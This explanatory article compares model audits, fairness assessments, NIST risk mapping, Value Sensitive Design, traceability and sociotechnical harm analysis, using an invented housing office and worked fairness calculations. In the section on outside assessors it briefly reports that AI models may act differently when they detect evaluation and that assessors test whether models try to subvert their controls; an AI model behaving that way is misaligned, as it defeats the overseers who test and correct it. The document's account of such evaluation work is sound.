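# Sociotechnical harm analysis compared with model audits, fairness assessments, NIST AI RMF mapping, Value Sensitive Design and requirements traceability

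## Deployed AI systems, harms and the methods compared

Sociotechnical harm analysis is a family of methods for finding out how people, software and institutions together produce harm. It is one of six approaches an organisation can use to learn how an AI system affects people. The others are model audits, fairness assessments, the mapping step of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Value Sensitive Design, and requirements traceability. The six come from different fields, including statistics, software engineering and accident investigation, and they do not all examine the same thing. Much of the disagreement over them is about whether findings from testing a model also hold for the court, hospital or housing office that uses it.

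### Model, AI system, sociotechnical system

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs such as scores, labels or text. An AI system is the model together with its data, interface, surrounding software and settings, as deployed. A sociotechnical system includes the AI system, the people and organisations that build it, run it or are affected by it, and the rules involved.

The meaning of "AI system" varies between texts. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and the boundary between the two was often unclear. For neural networks, they propose that the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and that the system adds further components, including an interface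 for inputs and outputs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The EU's AI Act does too. According to a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". But in *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement of people and technology.

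Who is held responsible for a harm can depend on the boundary between the model and the rest of the application. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components outside the model had elicited the behaviour.

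Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, a British research group formed after the Second World War. A mine owner had bought large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gain. The Tavistock researchers found that the machines had broken up the small, stable teams in which miners had worked, competed and been paid by weight. They concluded that the owner could restore the mine's efficiency only by treating machinery and social structure as one unit. Chen and Metcalf add that such an analysis complements technical work and does not replace the need to check whether the code runs and meets the customer's specification.

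### Why a sound part need not make a sound whole

Some properties of a system, such as an aircraft's weight, can be calculated by adding up the values for its parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which this kind of reasoning works: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and an analyst can examine the interactions two at a time and combine the results. These conditions often do not hold for safety. The handbook describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them even though no part of any car had failed. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

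Leveson and Thomas call such properties emergent because they arise from how the parts interact. Kroll and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They class a model's scores on fairness, safety or alignment benchmarks as component-level properties, meaning facts about one part examined in isolation. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

Two screening tools can each look fair but produce an unfair result together. The textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* writes this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". Suppose that applicants must pass two tools in sequence, and that each tool passes members of one group at 0.85 times the rate of the reference group. Each tool looks acceptable, because a common warning sign is a ratio below 0.80 (the disparate impact ratio). But the ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which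 is below that threshold.

### Hazard and harm

A harm is an adverse effect that people or groups experience from a system in use. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under some conditions. For example, an unlocked medicine cabinet on a children's ward is a hazard even when no child is near it.

The definition of hazard comes from safety engineering. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define it as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case conditions in the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an analysis of safety cases for advanced AI, uses the word more broadly for any "potential source of harm". *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves "AI incident" for events in which harm occurs and "AI hazard"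 for events that could plausibly lead to harm. An analyst who looks for dangerous states can find one before anything happens, when an office that logs only events would have nothing to record.

"Loss" in the engineers' sense also differs from harm. The INCOSE slides list reputational damage and a delayed product launch as losses, so a company can carry out a thorough hazard analysis that mainly protects itself. Safety engineers also traditionally considered a narrow range of harms. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the field dealt with physical and environmental damage, has begun to include some psychological harm, and is only now moving towards a sociotechnical view.

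The usual reference for a wider list of harms is *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023). They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, grouped the harms described there, and tested the grouping on product managers, engineers, ethicists and social scientists. The final grouping has five types of harm.

| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
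|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups in areas that affect material well-being | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, and minority home-seekers see fewer homes |
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordination of a social group | Searches for Black-sounding names bring up adverts with the word "arrest" more often than searches for white-sounding names |
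| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups, along lines of identity | Speech recognition gets 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency | After a woman leaves a controlling partner, she discovers that a second person is connecting to her car through its app |
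| Social system | The development or use of systems has adverse effects on society at large | Automated accounts spread propaganda and give the illusion of mass agreement |

Shelby and colleagues' interpersonal type of harm is broader than its name suggests. It includes the loss of agency people suffer when they must use a particular technology to reach a basic service such as housing, or have no adequate way to contest an algorithm's decision.

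Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap. A speech recogniser that mis-transcribes some accents is a quality-of-service problem on a phone, and it can become an allocative one when an employer uses it to screen video applications. The list rests mostly on computing research with a largely Eurocentric outlook and leaves out the work of community advocates, so a harm may be missing simply because academics have not written about it.

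### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which Bengio and colleagues phrase as "did I build the system right?" Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned, which they phrase as "did I build the right system?"

A system can pass verification but fail validation. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs detected contact with the ground, but also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Kroll and colleagues describe a model in American health care that helped allocate care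 to high-risk patients, using the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the severity of the illness. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Researchers disagree about how much validation can catch. Kroll and colleagues argue that, in ordinary engineering practice, both checks test components under assumed conditions and rarely capture how the whole system will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues define validation more broadly, in terms of the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Under that definition, validation should also cover how the system works in the office where it is used. The definition doesn't specify whose needs take priority when they conflict, as they often do in public services. An office may need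 speed, for example, while an applicant needs somebody to read the file.

### The five abstraction traps

Much of the later debate goes back to *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which criticizes the research field that builds fairness into machine learning. Computer scientists learn to describe a system as a black box with inputs and outputs. Fairness researchers had done the same, writing down a mathematical definition of fairness and then making the box satisfy it. Selbst and colleagues object that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that ascribing them to a tool alone is a category error. They describe five ways of making this error. Their main example is the pretrial risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court and which a judge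 sees before deciding on release, bail or detention.

The framing trap is a failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, the vendor of a tool that recommends whether to release defendants may guarantee that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in the recommendations will stay below some limit. Judges make the final decision, however, and the guarantee does not cover their decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges release all 60 in one group, only 45 of the 60 in the other, and no one else, the release rates are 60 and 45 per cent, even though the tool recommended release at the same rate for both groups.

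A tool that suits one setting can mislead or do damage in another, a problem called the portability trap. Programmers prize reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse because predicting a loan default and predicting a missed court date look like the same task. But the social assumptions behind a tool are harder to transfer. Selbst and colleagues note that even two court districts may have local fairness concerns too different for a system to work well in both.

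The formalism trap is the mistake of reducing fairness to a mathematical definition. Fairness in law and ordinary life is procedural, context-dependent and politically contested, and no formula can capture all of this. American employment law has an "80 per cent rule" for comparing selection rates, the source of the 0.80 warning line. Researchers turned the rule into a measure of discrimination, but in law it is only a first step. A court then asks whether the employer's test is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Mathematics also cannot determine which of several conflicting definitions to use. That depends on the setting, since the more serious error may be a wrongful rejection in CV screening and a wrongful detention in criminal justice.

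Technology also changes the setting it enters, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their habits may shift as they see scores every day. Defendants may learn to answer a questionnaire strategically. Values can change too. American criminal law recognizes at least seven purposes of punishment, and a score that measures dangerousness tends to favor the one purpose that is now quantified.

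The last trap, the solutionism trap, is the failure to recognise that the best answer may involve no technology. A jurisdiction that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged with non-violent crimes by default, and then might not need a risk score. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers consider the traps in reverse order, starting with this one, because every later question assumes that somebody should build the tool.

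One difficulty with the argument is deciding how much to include in the analysis. If the judge belongs there, perhaps the police, the prosecutor and the local election do too. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they ask only that analysts draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element and state clearly what lies outside it. The paper also relies on illustrations to show that a fairness guarantee can fail in use, and it does not estimate how often this happens.

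### The six methods

NIST researchers Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) similarly wrote in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that attempts to deal with AI bias concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked human and institutional sources. The methods compared here differ in how far they extend beyond data and algorithms.

- A model audit is a structured examination of a model's behaviour and documents against stated criteria.
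- A fairness assessment measures how outcomes or errors fall across groups of people.
- The MAP function is the part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in which an organisation records the context, uses, components and likely impacts of a system.
- Value Sensitive Design is a design method in which designers identify the values of those affected, including people who never use the technology, and build those values into it.
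- Requirements traceability is the ability to follow each requirement back to its source and forward to design, tests and operation.
- Sociotechnical harm analysis looks for harm in the interactions of people, technology and organisations, often with a hazard analysis such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook.

### An invented example: the housing office

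Applying all the methods to one case helps compare them on equal terms. The office in the following case is invented, so what a method finds or misses there is not evidence about real systems. The case is useful because its problems are known in advance, which is never true of a real office.

A city housing office buys a tool that scores applications for social housing. The tool's supplier is the vendor, and the office is the deployer because it uses the tool on people. Applicants fill in an online form and upload documents. The tool reads the documents, and its model scores each application. Officers see the applications as a ranked list and decide who is offered a flat, which flat they are offered, and who is refused. The arrangement has six problems.

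1. The tool misreads foreign documents, so its scores are less accurate for the applicants who submit them. This is a quality-of-service harm, and it turns into an allocative one when a wrong score costs somebody a home.
2. In the officers' choices, women get fewer offers of sought-after flats, though not fewer offers overall. The harm is allocative, and it arises after the model has done its work.
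3. People without internet access never apply. They leave no records, so the office's data hold no trace of them.
4. On busy days officers accept the ranking without reading the files. This is a hazard: nothing bad follows when the ranking is right, and an undeserved refusal follows when it is wrong.
5. Refused applicants get no reason and cannot correct an error in their file. In the terms of Shelby and colleagues this is an interpersonal harm, a loss of agency.
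6. The office's policy promises human review of every refusal, but no test or log checks that the review takes place. The promise may be kept or broken, and the office cannot tell which.

The problems can also make one another worse. For example, suppose the file of an applicant with a foreign birth certificate arrives on a busy day. The tool misreads the certificate and lowers the applicant's score. The officer then accepts the ranking without reviewing the file. The refusal letter gives no reason that the applicant could challenge, and no log shows that the review was missing.

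## Model audits

Auditors in finance, aviation and medicine compare what an organisation does with the rules it is supposed to follow. A model audit applies the same idea to a trained model. Many audits measure accuracy, but measuring accuracy alone is not an audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as an audit only if the assessor is independent of the team that built the system, names a specific target, and compares it with stated expectations in order to hold somebody to account.

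The requirement that an auditor be independent is loose, since a separate team inside the same company qualifies. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation it audits, as a hired consultancy does, and external if it has none. Internal auditors can often start before launch and see code and data, but managers may ignore them or limit what they examine. External auditors choose what to audit and what to publish, but they usually have to work from what the system shows the public, and the company may dismiss their results or retaliate.

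### The SMACTR procedure

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff can run before a product goes on sale. The audit is called SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and financial auditing. They illustrate the procedure with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens families for child abuse.

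In the scoping stage, the auditors do little work on the system itself. The product team gives them a requirements document and confirms the ethical principles it accepts. The auditors look for similar products already in use, consider whom this one is likely to affect and how, and write an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want the reviewers to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. An ineffective screening tool could lead to a child's death or separate a family, while the worst outcome of the photo booth seems at first to be an annoyed customer.

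Mapping also comes before any tests. The auditors list the people who work on the product, chart the development process, and draw an overview of the engineering, which matters when several models feed one product. They interview engineers and managers to identify assumptions that the performance figures don't show. For example, a team that would rather miss a case than raise a false alarm has made a value judgment. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering exercise that lists the foreseeable ways a design can fail. This analysis shows how the photo booth could cause harm, because a smile detector will fail more often for people with autism and for people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face.

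Next, the auditors collect the documents that development should have produced and check them against a list. These include the model card, which describes what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. If any documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them or do so themselves. Reading the documents can be enough to reveal problems. For example, the datasheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.

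The auditors then use the failure analysis to decide what to test first. They give the system inputs designed to make it fail. For the child abuse tool, these might be varied family profiles that show whether the model associates risk with race or poverty. This stage produces the test results and a chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low, based on the likelihood and severity of the failure.

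In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and write a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also revise the risk analysis to account for how people will actually use or misuse the product, file the record in a design history, and write a summary report. The company may then drop the project. Raji and colleagues think the photo booth could go ahead with more varied training data and a screen that asks for consent, while the child abuse screening tool might stall or end at this stage.

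As written, the procedure requires auditors to ask about use and the people affected, but it has weak points. Auditors apply the organisation's own principles as criteria, and critics have called such principles vague. Nobody has settled how similar a model's performance must be across groups for an auditor to accept it. The "stakeholder map" lists the people who take part in the audit, mostly inside the company, so the audit considers the people on whom the product is used mainly in the review and the impact assessment. Raji and colleagues warn that internal auditors share an interest with their employer, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Their two worked cases are hypothetical and show how to carry out the procedure, so they do not establish how much harm it prevents.

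### What auditors are allowed to see

What an auditor can find depends heavily on their level of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

| Access | What auditors can do | Faults they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs | Wrong, harmful or unequal outputs on the inputs they thought to try |
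| Grey-box | See some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | The same faults, through a better-aimed search |
| White-box | Inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers fixed in training), and train it further | Rare failures, dormant abilities, and unwanted associations inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Faults in data and method, and risks that the developer already knew about |

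Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, because an auditor cannot run tests with only the documents, and access to all of the model's weights does not show who labelled the training data.

Black-box auditors cannot try every input, so their tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box auditors also cannot test a system's components separately. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the auditor sees only the harmless result and learns nothing about the model behind the filter.

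White-box methods let auditors search for failures without guessing. With an image model, for instance, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, then use those calculations to find an image that makes the model fail. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by small degrees. White-box access can also help show that a model lacks a flaw. Suppose auditors want to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access they can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while white-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups by that activity, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that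 these methods are imperfect.

Auditors usually need the developer's internal documents and training data to trace a fault to its source. If an unrepresentative group produced the training data, auditors can get an idea of which social biases to test for. Dataset audits have found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. The developer's internal reports show how it responded when its own tests found a problem.

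*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works on every type of model, anyone with access can repeat the queries, and it carries less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues would not dispute that auditors need at least this much. The disagreement is over the paper's further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim can hold only if auditors test the version people will use, with the same settings and kinds of input, and the model does not behave differently when tested.

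### Gender Shades

The best-known black-box audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified the gender of a person in a photograph. Existing collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They then ran the photographs through all three products and counted the errors for each combination of gender and skin type.

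IBM's product misclassified 12.1 per cent of all the faces, but its error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The rates for those two groups were 34.5 and 0.8 per cent for Face++, and 20.8 and 0 per cent for Microsoft.

A black-box audit can compare competing products directly. This one tested three products on the same set of photographs, so the companies could not dismiss the gap as a quirk of one system. According to Birhane and colleagues, the audit led to improvements in the products and helped to establish algorithm auditing as a field. They think it mattered that the audit named its targets, since a company can more easily ignore a finding about facial analysis in general. But error counts could not show which part of each product's development had caused the gap, and the audit did not cover what a shop or a police force did with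 the output.

### What published audits examine

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 to see what auditors study. Some were commentary on auditing itself. Most of the actual audits examined a product, model or algorithm, and others examined datasets. Only 15 of the 337 papers with abstracts, or about 4 per cent, were what they call ecosystem audits, which also examine the communities and institutions around a system. In one, researchers held workshops with child welfare workers and with families affected by the agencies' algorithms.

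The survey also suggests that audits in practice often cover only something like SMACTR's testing stage. Most of the academic work measured bias, fairness or unequal effects. Researchers seldom worked on discovering harms or on getting anyone to act on the results. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent of abstracts for product, model and algorithm audits, compared with a third of abstracts for ecosystem audits. The sample is skewed, since it comes from computing conferences and leaves out economics, sociology and general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, which may contain more work on institutions.

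Audits outside universities use more varied methods. Journalists combine statistics with interviews and documents, and Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists' audits have had the greatest effect. Work by the American outlets ProPublica and The Markup prompted regulatory action, including a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts. One problem with commercial audits is that the client often decides what the auditor examines. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. The company later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to a federal regulator.

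Birhane and colleagues found that audits with a specific target and specific demands had more effect than diffuse ones, even though a narrow audit can hide the larger causes of a problem. They advise auditors to be specific while still considering the wider context, though doing both on one budget is hard.

### Outside assessors at AI companies in 2026

Developers can object that white-box and outside-the-box audits might leak trade secrets or the model itself. One solution Casper and colleagues proposed was to bring auditors onto the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects nuclear sites. Anthropic and OpenAI began doing this in autumn 2026.

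Earlier evaluations gave the companies more control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In a pilot earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

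On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

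Redaction can greatly affect what the public learns from an audit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's review of a confidential Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the public version, the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

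OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Transluce will also disclose which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

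Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published as the work proceeds. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward.

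OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but is glad the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so neither company can yet be held to one.

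These assessors study how companies train, test and monitor their most advanced models. A city that buys a scoring tool gains little directly from this work, but it could settle the same questions in its contract with the vendor, most importantly who decides on access and who may publish the results.

### How much a test result can support

The main advantage of model audits is that they can be repeated. An auditor can run the same inputs through a model after every update, or through several vendors' models before a purchase, and compare the results. Interviews and workshops cannot be repeated in this way because participants change over time and remember earlier sessions. With enough access, an auditor can also trace a fault to a particular dataset or component, which an engineer can then repair. For example, a team that learns its training data has no Black women's faces can act on that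 finding within a month.

An audit's result applies to the model version tested and to the kinds of input the auditors chose. If the model can detect that it is being tested, good behaviour in the audit is poor evidence of good behaviour in use. Apollo Research reports from its earlier work with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour.

Even a perfect account of the model would leave out much of what produces harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many of the risks at AI companies depend as much on how the company works as on the model. They depend, for example, on whether the company monitors every deployment and how it reacts to worrying behaviour. The point applies at least as well to a public office, where the procedures may be older than the software and nobody may have written them down.

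### The housing office

An auditor of the housing tool could prepare pairs of invented applications with the same income, family and need, but with domestic documents in one and foreign documents in the other. If the tool read both sets correctly, the two scores would match. In this office they often differ, so the auditor would find problem 1, the less accurate scores for applicants with foreign documents.

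Black-box access is enough for this, and the office already has it as a user of the tool. Finding the cause takes more access, because the auditor would need to ask the vendor for the text that the tool extracted from each document, correct it by hand and run the scoring again. If the scores then agree, the fault lies in the document reader, not the scoring model. An auditor who tested only the scoring model, on clean typed data, would have missed the problem.

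Problem 2, in which women get fewer offers of the sought-after flats, arises after the ranking, when officers decide which flat to offer to whom. An auditor who tested pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex would find equal scores and have nothing to report.

The other four problems also lie outside the model. The audit tests the model only on applications, so it leaves out people without internet access who never apply (problem 3). On busy days, officers accept the model's ranking without reading the files (problem 4), but the ranking is the same as on a quiet day. White-box access might help an auditor explain a score, but refused applicants would still get no reason and no way to correct their file (problem 5). The promise of human review is unverified (problem 6) because of a gap in the office's own records.

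An audit that followed SMACTR in full and covered the office as well as the vendor's product might come closer. Reviewers who asked at the outset whom the tool affects could think of people without internet access, and an auditor who requested the log of human reviews would find that none exists. But someone would first have to include the office in the audit's scope, and a vendor that commissions an audit of its own product has little reason to do that.

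## Fairness assessments

A fairness assessment compares results between groups of people. Model auditors often supply their own test inputs, whereas fairness assessors usually work from records of real cases, so they can examine officials' decisions as well as the scores those officials saw. Some audits are also fairness assessments, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of facial analysis products, which compared error rates by gender and skin type.

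An assessor needs a list of cases, the decision in each case, and the group each person belongs to. Some measures also require the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. The assessor then calculates a rate for each group and the gaps or ratios between the rates. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on hard decisions about which cases to count, which groups to compare and what to accept as the true outcome.

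### The main measures

Consider a tool that gives each person a positive or negative result. "Positive" means only that the tool selects or flags somebody, which may be good news (a job interview) or bad (a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date). An assessor can calculate five figures for each group:

- the selection rate, which is the share of the group with a positive result;
- the base rate (p), which is the share for whom a positive result would be correct;
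- the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of true negatives whom the tool marks positive;
- the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of true positives whom the tool marks negative;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive results that are correct.

The usual fairness measures compare these figures between a group A and a group B.

| Measure | Formula | Harm it can signal |
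|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate of A = selection rate of B | Allocative: one group gets fewer jobs, loans or homes |
| Disparate impact ratio | selection rate of A ÷ selection rate of the reference group | Allocative, as above, with 0.80 as a common warning line |
| Equalised odds | FPR of A = FPR of B, and FNR of A = FNR of B | Quality of service: the tool makes more mistakes about one group. Also allocative, if the mistakes cost people something |
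| Predictive parity | PPV of A = PPV of B | Allocative: officials trust a positive result equally for everyone, but it is wrong more often for one group |

Fairness measures detect hazards more directly than harms. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from AI ethics research, nearly half of them about fairness, and traced each to the hazard and harm it could signal. Demographic parity, for example, describes how a system distributes its outputs. An uneven distribution is a hazard, which might cause harm by leading lenders to deny people loans or by reinforcing a stereotype.

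Demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio are easy to calculate because they don't require information about who should have been selected, but a tool can satisfy both while choosing poorly from one group. For example, an employer's screening tool could select the best 10 per cent of male applicants and a random 10 per cent of female applicants for interview. The selection rates would match even though the women were chosen without regard to their qualifications. Checking for equalised odds would reveal the problem, but only if the employer knew which of the rejected women were qualified.

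### Why the measures conflict

A tool generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity if the groups have different base rates, simply because of how the two criteria are defined.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who are truly positive is pN, and the tool finds a share 1 − FNR of them:

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of positive results that are correct, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

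false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

To get the false positive rate, divide by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative. N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, the right-hand side differs, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose a pretrial tool flags defendants likely to miss a court date. Half of group A and a fifth of group B would miss it, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

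| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss court | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups. But a defendant in group A who would have come to court is four times as likely to get a false flag as one in group B.

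An engineer could raise the false positive rate in group B to 0.20 to match group A's. The tool would then wrongly flag 160 of the 800 people in group B who would have attended, as well as the 160 people it flags correctly. Only half the flags in group B would be right, compared with 80 per cent in group A, so a judge who treated all flags alike would misjudge group B. Neither version satisfies demographic parity, because the tool flags 50 per cent of group A in both, but 20 per cent of group B before the change and 32 per cent after it.

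The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives, and it is mild when the base rates are close. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates are 0.20 and about 0.16, a gap that many people might accept. When the base rates are far apart, better engineering can reduce the errors in both groups, but somebody still has to choose which inequality to tolerate. A defendant who would spend weeks in jail because of a false flag has good reason to care most about the false positive rate, while the PPV is more useful to a judge deciding how far to rely on a flag.

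### The four-fifths rule, chance and small groups

The 80 per cent (or four-fifths) rule comes from 1978 American guidelines on employee selection. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.40/0.50, or exactly 0.80. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

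The ratio between two groups' rates depends on whether the assessor counts successes or failures. Suppose an office approves 98 per cent of one group's applications for a benefit and 94 per cent of another's. The ratio of approvals is 0.96, which is close to equal, but the refusal rates are 2 and 6 per cent, so members of the second group are three times as likely to be refused. When almost everyone receives a benefit, comparing refusals is more informative.

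The ratio is unstable when groups are small. If five of ten men and four of ten women get an interview, the ratio is 0.80, and one more rejected woman would bring it down to 0.60. Assessors therefore add a significance test, which estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is significant if this probability is below 5 per cent. When groups are large, even a small gap can be significant. If a tool selects 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 49 per cent of 100,000 women, the gap is highly significant, although the ratio is 0.98. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports the ratio, the test result and the group sizes together, which helps readers avoid relying on an unstable ratio or mistaking a significant gap for a large one.

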